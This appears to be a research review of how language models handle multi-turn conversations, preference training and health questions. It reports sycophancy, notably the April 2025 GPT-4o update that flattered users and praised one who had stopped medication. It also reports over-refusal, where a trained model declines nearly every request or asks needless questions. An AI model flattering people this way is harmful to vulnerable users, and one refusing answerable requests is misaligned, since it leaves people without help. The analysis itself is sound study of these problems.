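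The researchers took 300 conversations between people, in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a charity donation. For each of that person's messages, they gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and had it write a replacement. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both versions. Because the model and the person were responding to the same history, differences between them can't be due to earlier differences in the conversation.

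Shaikh and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act, such as a follow-up question, a clarifying question or an acknowledgement. The rates in their results table imply a slightly smaller average, about 73%, and the gap varied a lot with the type of conversation. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11% of its emotional-support messages, compared with 28% for people, but in English lessons the two rates were almost equal at 12%. It never asked a clarifying question when giving support or seeking donations, but people did so in only 3% and 0.3% of messages, respectively. Acknowledgements counted only if the message did nothing else, so "I understand" followed by advice didn't qualify. Some of the gap in acknowledgements may therefore reflect GPT-3.5's longer replies.

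To look for the cause, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, an open model, first on example conversations and then with DPO, and repeated the emotional-support test after each stage:

| Share of messages | People | Mistral after SFT | Mistral after DPO | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 10.8% |
| Acknowledgements | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

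Preference training (DPO) reduced follow-up questions by a fifth but raised acknowledgements by more than half, so the total number of grounding acts went up slightly. The margins of error before and after DPO overlap for all three acts. The timing of the acts changed more consistently, matching people's timing less and less as DPO continued.

Mistral may have asked fewer questions after training because of its preference data. An AI model had supplied the preferences, and 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Mistral therefore learned a bias that was already in the data, and it might have learned the opposite from different data. However, Llama models trained on real human preferences changed in a similar direction. Their rate of grounding acts fell by an average of 7% after PPO and 12% after DPO, and their agreement with people on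 when to use these acts fell by about 40%.

This is reasonable evidence that preference training can make a model worse at checking what the user means, but weak evidence that RLHF caused most of the gap in ChatGPT. Mistral asked fewer questions than people even before preference training, and DPO lowered its rate by only 4 percentage points, while GPT-3.5 was 17 points below people. An OpenAI model trained much like the company's earlier instruction-following models asked follow-up questions in 29% of its messages, about as often as people. Something in the later chat models' training or design probably lowered the rate, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to show what it was.

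GPT-3.5 asked more questions when instructed to clarify, follow up and show empathy. It asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, 50% more often than people did. But the timing of its questions still matched people's poorly, and the few clarifying questions it asked came at the wrong moments.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Laban and colleagues directly measured whether a model ends up doing what the user wanted, which counting questions doesn't show. They took tasks with known answers and split each request into pieces, or *shards*, which the user reveals one message at a time.

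One of their examples is a school mathematics problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages mention his sister, the 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and, last, the melting. After the fourth message, 3 hours is a sensible answer. The fifth message makes it wrong, so the model has to abandon an answer it may already have given.

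The researchers prepared 600 such requests, covering Python programs, database queries, commands to other software, school mathematics, captions for tables and summaries of long documents. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each of three formats, producing more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

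On average, models scored 39% lower when the request arrived in pieces than when it came in one message. Splitting and rewording the request explain little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces together as a list kept 95% of their single-message score. The rules even favoured the models, since a conversation ended as soon as any answer was right, even after wrong ones.

Laban and colleagues attribute most of the loss to reliability. For each task they compared a model's best and worst runs, using the 90th and 10th percentiles of its ten scores:

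$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}, \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90} - P_{10}.$$

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs, rose by 112% to about 50 points. This shows that the models could often still do the task, but not that randomness caused their inconsistency. On tasks scored as right or wrong, a model that succeeds in six runs out of ten has a 90th percentile score of 100 and a 10th percentile score of 0, so almost any partial loss of accuracy counts as unreliability. The gap was still about 30 points when the models were made to choose their most likely words, which removes nearly all the randomness.

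Real users rarely reveal one small fact per message, but in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the request into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. Using more pieces made little difference. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason before each reply, lost about as much as the other models. Their replies were also a third longer, which left more room for assumptions the user hadn't made.

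### Newer models and requests that change

The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li, Fu and colleagues ran the sharded tasks on newer ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3. These losses can't be compared directly with the 39%, which is a percentage of the original score. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original study, so some of the apparent progress comes from differences in how the researchers ran the test. Within the new study, Luna still lost points, but about 30% fewer than GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a 17% drop across ten models that answered factual questions from memory.

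Users also change their minds. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulated three kinds of change. A user looking for a restaurant in New York might reveal a detail (she is vegan), correct one (she meant Brooklyn) or switch tasks (she now wants to book a table). Each conversation ended with a request from an existing test, so an automatic check could score the last answer. In the fullest version each kind of change happened twice over seven messages. GPT 5.5 got these results:

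| Share of tasks solved | One message | Details revealed | Details corrected | Task switched | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 76% | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| Web research | 65% | 46% | 61% | 62% | 57% |
| Software repairs | 86% | 80% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

In mathematics, which had the largest sample at 200 problems, GPT 5.5's score fell only 3 points when details were revealed gradually. Most of its overall decline came from switching tasks. The other rows are noisier. The fall from 86% to 80% in software is a difference of three tasks out of 50, and in web research GPT 5.5 did better with all three kinds of change than with gradual disclosure alone, which is hard to explain except by chance. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero on the software tasks because it used up its allowance of 100 tool calls per message,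 so that score partly reflects the researchers' limit.

Length alone doesn't seem to lower accuracy. When Tack and colleagues lengthened GPT 5.1's mathematics conversations from four messages to seven by repeating earlier ones, its accuracy stayed at about 87%. Filling the three extra messages with new changes lowered it to 82%. When asked to state what the user currently wanted, GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time after two new details and 96% after two corrections, but only 82% after two task switches. Some of these errors may be excusable, because after a switch the model has to work out which earlier facts still apply, and a person could get that wrong too.

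Medical conversations show a similar pattern. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on threads of questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The later questions differ from the first, however, and may simply be harder. The sharded tests avoid this problem by using the same task in both formats.

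All of these studies compare conversation formats, and they show that models follow a request less well when it arrives in pieces or changes. None includes a matching model without preference training, so they can't show whether RLHF worsens this weakness, reduces it or has no effect on it. None tested the GPT-6 models that ChatGPT now uses.

### Why models lose track

Laban and colleagues suspect that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on their own earlier answers. They call on developers to make models more reliable over many turns. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree about the root cause. They say the model misunderstands what a particular user means by an ambiguous message, and that better training alone can't solve this.

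They split the probability of a response $R$, given the conversation $C$, into two parts:

$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_I P(R\mid I)\;P(I\mid C).$$

Here $I$ is a possible intent, $P(I\mid C)$ is the probability that the model infers that intent, and $P(R\mid I)$ is the probability that it then gives the response. Suppose a model solves 95% of problems when it infers the user's intent correctly, but does so only 60% of the time. If it never reaches the right answer after inferring the wrong intent, it succeeds 57% of the time, and better problem-solving can add at most 3 percentage points.

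According to Liu and colleagues, a model that can't determine what a user means defaults to what an average user would mean. A larger model learns the average user better, which doesn't help someone who isn't average. They also argue that the early guessing is a rational response to RLHF, which rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive answers. This fits the theoretical point that single-reply rewards undervalue asking a question, but they don't test their explanation by changing the reward.

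The proposed remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the main model answers. It uses short guidelines drawn from earlier failures and successes. On four of the sharded tasks, it raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6%, compared with a little over 90% for requests that came in one message. The mediator raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 20 points, compared with 3 points for a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier messages.

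This is good evidence that models misread the request, but it doesn't support the claim about individual users. By the last message of a sharded test, the user has revealed every essential fact. The mediator received the same conversation as the model that failed. One of its guidelines was to collect the facts the user had given and ignore the AI's replies, which is sound advice whoever the user is. The test also couldn't have captured personal habits, since the same program played every user.

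That guideline suggests another explanation, which is that the model's own replies mislead it. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* tested this by replaying finished conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged". On tasks scored as right or wrong, this turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Some failures would have become successes on any second attempt. But in a check on 40 selected conversations, blanking the replies raised the average score by 36 points more than generating the last answer again.

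Removing earlier replies helped a lot when the model had to issue commands to other software but hurt when it was writing a program, presumably because the earlier drafts contained useful work. Replacing each reply with equally long filler gave almost the same result as replacing it with a single word, so length wasn't responsible for the effect. The average gain across all tasks and models was under 3 points, so deleting all of a chatbot's replies is a poor remedy.

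Other results also suggest that the conversation history itself contributes to the problem. When Laban and colleagues added a final message restating everything the user had said, GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59% to 77%, still below the 91% it scored when given the same pieces with no earlier conversation. The restatement should have removed any uncertainty about the request, so that uncertainty probably doesn't explain the whole problem.

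The two accounts are largely compatible. Unreliability describes the pattern of failures, while misreading the request explains why many of them happen. A typical failure probably involves both: the model guesses at a missing detail, bases its answer on the guess and later treats that answer as part of what the user wanted. Better training can't supply a fact that the user never gives, but it might teach a model to wait, ask or discard its guess, and several experiments have tried this.

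### Rewarding the whole conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed the reward so that a reply earns credit for what happens after it. Let $h_t$ be the conversation so far, $y_t$ the model's reply, $g$ the user's goal and $f$ the messages that follow. The reward for the reply is

$$\text{MR}(y_t\mid h_t,g)=E_{f\sim P(f\mid h_t,y_t)}\big[R^*(h_t,y_t,f\mid g)\big],$$

the average score of the conversations that could follow from it. They calculated the score of a conversation $c$ as

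$$R^*(c\mid g)\approx S(c,g)-\min[\lambda\,n(c),\,1]+J(c),$$

where $S$ measures success at the task, $n$ is the number of tokens, $\lambda$ sets the charge for length, and $J$ is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

A language model plays the user for the next few messages, several times over. As an invented example, suppose a clarifying question leads to success in two of three simulated continuations, with a length penalty of 0.2 and a rating of 0.8. Its reward is 0.67 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.27. If an immediate answer leads to success in one of three, with a penalty of 0.3 and a rating of 0.5, its reward is 0.53. One of the paper's own examples follows the same pattern. A user asked for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply gave the program at once, with extra steps nobody had requested, while another first asked about the user's preferences.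 A reward for immediate helpfulness favoured the first reply. A reward for immediate correctness gave both zero, because the first reply's program was wrong and the second reply contained no program. When the reward was based on looking two or three messages ahead, the question scored higher.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in this way, using supervised examples, PPO and DPO. The best versions solved 16.5% of mathematics problems and wrote working programs 14% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 11% for the same model prompted to ask questions. The 18.5% gain in task performance that the paper highlights is relative, and the model still failed most of these tasks. On document writing, rewards that took later turns into account worked better than any reward for the immediate reply. That comparison is the most direct test here of the idea that single-reply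 rewards limit models.

They then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an AI's help. Each person exchanged at least eight rounds of messages with the original model, the prompted model or CollabLLM, without knowing which. Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and that people who used it finished 10.4% faster than those who used the original model. One user complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another said CollabLLM asked for information it already had. The participants rated their own documents, so the study doesn't show whether an independent reader would have found the writing better.

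CollabLLM also asks more needless questions. On a separate set of questions, some clear and some ambiguous, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. If both kinds of mistake count equally, CollabLLM makes fewer mistakes than the original only when at least about a third of questions are ambiguous. Failing to ask a patient about a symptom she left out can do far more harm than wasting a few seconds on a needless question about a blog post, so it is probably worth accepting more unnecessary questions from a medical chatbot than from a writing assistant.

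CollabLLM's training reward came from simulated users, automatic scores and an AI judge, not from human preferences. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method closer to RLHF, which still learns from preferences but compares two whole conversations instead of single replies. In simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, it did better than versions of RLHF that judged one turn at a time. However, people take much longer to rate whole conversations, and a single verdict doesn't show which message made one conversation better.

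### Teaching a model to ask or wait

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained the missing behaviour more directly by rewarding a 7-billion-parameter model for asking useful questions. GPT-4 wrote an ideal answer to each request using a profile of a fictional user's background and tastes. The smaller model didn't have the profile, so it had to ask. The researchers simulated ten conversations for each combination of user and task and kept the one that made the ideal answer most probable. They trained the model on the questions in it and on final answers, because training on the questions alone made the model worse at answering. After two rounds of training, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 72% of tasks.

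Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy*, trained models to answer only when they had enough information. The training conversations presented mathematics and programming problems in pieces, and some ended before the user had given everything needed. The model received a reward of 1 for correctly answering a complete problem or for declining to answer an incomplete one. When requests arrived in pieces, Qwen3-8B kept 62.6% of its accuracy before training and 75.1% after. It also improved at database queries, which it hadn't trained on. Training the same model to imitate conversations from a stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, left the figure almost unchanged at 62.7%.

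The balance between the two rewards mattered greatly. Rewarding only correct answers made the smaller Qwen3-1.7B less likely to hold back than before. When half of its training conversations were unsolvable, it declined 93% of incomplete problems but kept only 27% of its accuracy on complete ones, because it had learned to decline nearly everything. A developer who wants fewer hasty answers from a medical chatbot could make the same mistake and produce one that never gives a definite answer.

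Tack and colleagues used a simpler reward that depended only on whether the last answer was right. After fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning on conversations with changing requests, Qwen3-4B's score on school mathematics rose from 64% to 76% in such conversations, and from 94% to 95% when the problem came in one message. They trained and tested the model on the same kind of problem, so the result doesn't show that the skill carries over to other subjects. It does contradict the claim that better training can't help, because the model improved without a mediator or a record of the user's habits.

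Multi-turn training doesn't always work. *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning* (2025) tried three ways of including simple feedback in training. They helped little over several turns and made the model worse at solving problems in a single turn. The successful methods used more specific rewards, for a correct final answer, a useful question or a justified refusal to guess. All of these rewards require someone to know the user's goal in advance.

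Models also find it easier to notice that information is missing than to work out what to ask. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) gave models incomplete problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The models noticed that information was missing but underestimated how much, and they stopped asking before they had enough to determine the answer. A reward for asking at least one question would not penalize this failure, because a doctor who asked about a patient's pain but not his medicines would still earn it.

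## What ChatGPT's use by the public has shown

ChatGPT's logs contain requests from hundreds of millions of real people, whereas simulated users have goals that researchers write in advance. The logs also contain people's reactions, some of which OpenAI has used to train the model.

### What people ask for, and whether they seem satisfied

By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages each week, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, sampled about 1.1 million conversations and took one message from each. To protect privacy, a language model sorted the messages and nobody read them. The sample excludes business accounts, deleted conversations, and users who were under 18, were not logged in, or had opted out of sharing data for training.

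Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29% of ChatGPT messages. By mid-2025, writing and looking for information each made up 24%. Programming accounted for 4.2%. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9%, though at June 2025's volume that 1.9% would be about 50 million messages a day. By then, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier.

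Over the whole sample, 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% only expressed a view or feeling. A larger share of the prompts used to train InstructGPT asked for open-ended writing. Advice is harder for a labeler to judge than a poem, because its value often depends on circumstances only the user knows.

Chatterji and colleagues estimated user satisfaction by having a model label each exchange good, bad or unknown, based on whether the user's next message sounded pleased or displeased. Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The ratio of good to bad exchanges was above 7 for self-expression, which includes small talk and relationships, but 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media.

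Better models may explain some of the rise, but the users and their requests also changed over those months. Differences between topics are also hard to interpret, because users complain at once when a program crashes but may thank ChatGPT for bad advice about a quarrel. People who leave without replying give no signal of whether they were satisfied. OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the model that judged satisfaction.

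This study groups health with fitness, beauty and self-care. Tutoring and how-to advice made up two thirds of practical guidance, so health and creative ideas together accounted for less than a tenth of all messages. In January 2026, OpenAI estimated that more than 5% of messages worldwide concerned health care, as reported in Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026). One in four of more than 800 million regular users sent a health question each week, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*, though its headline wrongly gives a worldwide figure as an American one. In the United States, 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week were about health insurance, including bills and claims, so "health use" covers more than symptoms.

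Seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT took place outside normal clinic hours, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. OpenAI presented this as a sign that people turn to ChatGPT when clinics are closed, but the share would be nearly as high if people asked health questions at random times while awake. A clinic open from nine to five on weekdays is closed for 64% of the waking hours of someone who sleeps eight hours a night.

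Chat logs are the best source on how much people use ChatGPT and how they word their requests, but they seldom show whether the user was better off. If a woman asks about chest pain and thanks ChatGPT for its answer, OpenAI can see the exchange but not whether she had heartburn or a heart attack, or whether she went to hospital.

### The April 2025 update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were then using, after adding a reward signal to its training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

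The ratings were one of several changes in the update, which also altered how the model used fresher data and *memory* (information from a user's past conversations). OpenAI normally tests such changes separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. According to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective.

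Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence:

- Offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.
- In an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared measures such as their ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like it.
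- Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They worried more about tone and style, and sycophancy did not come up explicitly, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The test was badly suited to catching the fault because it counted thumbs-up ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for the kind of reply that gets them.

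OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a reported case in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Hearing things after stopping medication can be a sign of psychosis, and a doctor would treat it as urgent.

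Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, let more users test models before release, and offer a choice of personalities. In its second, fuller account, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would take its expert testers more seriously and publish the known limitations of each update. OpenAI did not promise in either account to stop training on users' ratings.

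This is the most direct public evidence that a feedback signal changed ChatGPT's behaviour. OpenAI, which knows how it trained the model, said that users' ratings could have contributed because they sometimes favour agreeable replies, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The sycophancy appeared with the update, and OpenAI removed it by restoring the earlier model. The episode also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about users' own ratings.

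Restoring the old model undid every change at once, which is good evidence that the update caused the behaviour but not that the ratings did. OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train two models that differed only in that signal and count the sycophantic replies from each. It has not published such a comparison.

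OpenAI's accounts also leave it unclear how new the signal was. In the first, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as part of how it teaches its models in general, but in the second it said this update had added a signal based on them. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for years. If earlier models had learned from ratings without becoming so sycophantic, how heavily the signal was weighted probably mattered more than whether it was used at all.

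### Sycophancy since then

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. It scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use and used the score as part of the reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

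These tests measure flattery directly, so they are better evidence than April's approval ratings. In the fixed test, flattery fell by 64%, close to the fall in real use. But OpenAI didn't publish the actual rates, so a 75% fall could mean a drop from 40% of replies to 10%, or from 4% to 1%. If the graders used for testing resembled those used for training, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the flattery that those graders recognise.

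OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu on the day it released GPT-5. According to the data-labelling company Surge AI, some users complained online that GPT-5 was "stiff and robotic" and that GPT-4o had been more personable. OpenAI soon gave paying users access to GPT-4o again, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The users who complained may not have been typical, and a model can be warm without being sycophantic, but a developer that trains on approval has a reason to bring back whatever they missed.

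GPT-5.1 Instant, which followed in November 2025, was more conversational than its predecessor. It did somewhat worse on two sets of deliberately difficult conversations described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 5.6% to 11.7% when users showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 1.4% to 5.5% when they seemed emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. OpenAI did not identify a cause, though the friendlier manner is a plausible one.

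A/B tests of the same model suggested a slight improvement in the first area and a decline in the second, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI's fixed test conversations are close to a worst case because they are long and contain bad replies from earlier models. A/B tests instead cover ordinary use, where bad replies are so rare that a small test gives only a rough estimate.

By August 2026 OpenAI was also testing with simulated users who react to each reply, and counting every bad reply in a conversation instead of judging only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on that month's new default models, shows that in these tests acceptable replies in conversations about self-harm fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no such decline among real users and said it would investigate the difference. The report lists no evaluation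 for sycophancy as such, so a model could praise a hopeless business plan and still pass every test of how it handles psychosis, dependence and self-harm.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety evaluations, and says Astra should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. These are good signs for people in distress, but we can't tell from them how often Astra flatters everyone else.

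There is little independent evidence on current models. Some users still complain that ChatGPT is as sycophantic as ever. A journalist reached a different conclusion in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* after trying five ways to get it to flatter or agree, but five informal tests can't settle the matter. Anthropic has published a more detailed measurement of its own model, Claude, which Willison quotes. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures don't measure ChatGPT's rate, but they show that rates on particular subjects can be much higher than the average, so a separate figure for health would be useful.

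### Conversations that show distress

Agreeing with a user is most dangerous when the user is delusional or suicidal. By January 2026 OpenAI faced several lawsuits from people who said that relatives had harmed or killed themselves after using ChatGPT, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). OpenAI had by then retrained its default model for such conversations, and it published the results in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

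| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies to difficult conversations, judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies to difficult conversations, judged automatically, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

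Platformer calculated that the rates in the first row come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people a week, based on ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. The groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

Small detection errors can distort these estimates because the signs are so rare. Suppose 7 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds all seven but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would report about 17, more than twice the true number. OpenAI warned that its figures might change substantially as its methods improve. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT caused, worsened or eased anyone's distress. Many people have these symptoms without ever using a chatbot, and the logs contain no comparable group of non-users.

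More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the retraining by writing ideal replies, analysing and rating replies from different models, and reviewing OpenAI's approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in these conversations, which it used to teach the model and measure its progress. It did not specify whether the clinicians' ratings were used as a training reward or only for evaluation. The project therefore shows what can happen when experts help define good answers, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from replacing lay raters with experts.

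In conversations about psychosis or mania, the share of unacceptable replies fell from 73% to 8% under automatic grading, a reduction of 89%, while clinicians found a reduction of 39%. Different baselines may explain part of the gap, since the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the automatic test compared it with an earlier GPT-5. The model had also learned from the guides that defined success in the automatic test, and clinicians could object to things those guides left out, so their judgement is probably the better indication of how much the replies improved.

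The estimates from real use are also hard to attribute to the improved model alone, because OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models. For suicide and self-harm, it attributed the 65% fall to the new safeguards and the improved model together.

Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73% of the time on which of two answers was better. The tasks differ, but expertise evidently didn't remove disagreement. A model trained on the experts' majority view would still give some replies that a competent psychiatrist would reject.

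Scores for the same model can also change from one report to the next. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 50.7% of the tests of emotional reliance. In the GPT-5.1 report two weeks later, the same version scored 68.8%. The test had probably changed, so only scores from the same report can be compared safely. The October addendum also reports that accuracy on short factual questions fell from 46% to 44% after the retraining.

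### Learning from what users write next

A developer can see from a thumbs-down that something was wrong with a reply, but not what. Users' other behaviour can be more informative, and OpenAI already uses some of it. The company trained the program that chose between GPT-5's fast and reasoning models partly on when users switched models. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used people's follow-up messages to change the answers themselves, rather than which model gives them.

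Researchers used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations that people held with OpenAI's models through a service other than ChatGPT and agreed to share. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% returned to an earlier request with a correction, clarification or other feedback, and 4.8% repeated an earlier request without adding anything. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

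Chatterji and colleagues found satisfied reactions four times as common as dissatisfied ones, which seems to contradict this. Different definitions probably explain much of the difference, though the two collections also came from different services. Jin and colleagues count "Make it shorter" as feedback, but the person who writes it may be happy with the first draft. Any estimate of satisfaction based on follow-up messages depends heavily on how researchers classify such requests.

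Jin and colleagues tried two training methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In the first, the model used the user's feedback to rewrite an unsatisfactory reply, and DPO trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, which also works for requests that drew no feedback, the model wrote 64 replies and a reward model scored them against the user's preferences. The model was then trained to prefer the best reply to the worst. Both methods used a short summary of each user's preferences, drawn from past conversations.

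OpenAI's o3 then compared the trained models' replies with ChatGPT's original ones in conversations held back from training. The starting model won 32.5% of comparisons, and the model trained on rewrites won 52.0%. A control model, trained on fresh attempts written without the first reply or the feedback, won 46.3%. Most of the 19.5-point gain therefore came from training on new attempts, and about 6 points came from basing those attempts on the first reply and the user's feedback. Ten people who judged 50 exchanges each also preferred the trained models to the starting model, in 73% and 74% of cases.

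The summaries address the problem of using one score for people who want different things. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 50% preferred full answers and 36% concise ones, while 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. A reward model that is given a user's preferences doesn't have to default to the majority's. But flattery could improve a reply on at least one of the judge's three criteria, how the user would rate it overall. The other two were how well the reply suited the user's tastes and how well it followed the request.

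Some follow-up messages are also harmful, confused or inconsistent with the user's earlier requests. Jin and colleagues used reward models to filter the rewrites, and without this filter the gain shrank to 2.5 points. The method still depends on a model of which answers are good, so it adds to ordinary preference training more than it replaces it.

In a separate test with mathematics problems, simulated users pointed out which step of a solution was wrong but did not correct it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users knew where the errors were because they worked from human-checked solutions, whereas patients often don't know where the errors are. If ChatGPT correctly tells a man to keep taking his blood pressure tablets and he replies that he feels fine and doesn't need them, a rewrite that follows his feedback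 would give bad advice. A filter would have to detect the medical error to keep that rewrite out of the training data.

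## Health answers graded by physicians

A patient's thumbs-up is weak evidence that a chatbot's advice was medically sound. Physicians can judge that better, and researchers have had them grade chatbots' health answers since soon after ChatGPT's release. The results depend heavily on whether the physicians have to choose the better of two replies, assess how much of the right content a reply contains, or judge what could happen to a patient who followed it.

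### Why clinicians preferred ChatGPT's replies to doctors'

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer as volunteers. In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they put each question to it in a fresh session. Three licensed health professionals compared each ChatGPT reply with the physician's, without being told which was which. The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. Based on average ratings, 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies were good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. ChatGPT's replies were also rated empathetic or very empathetic more often, at 45.1% compared with 4.6%.

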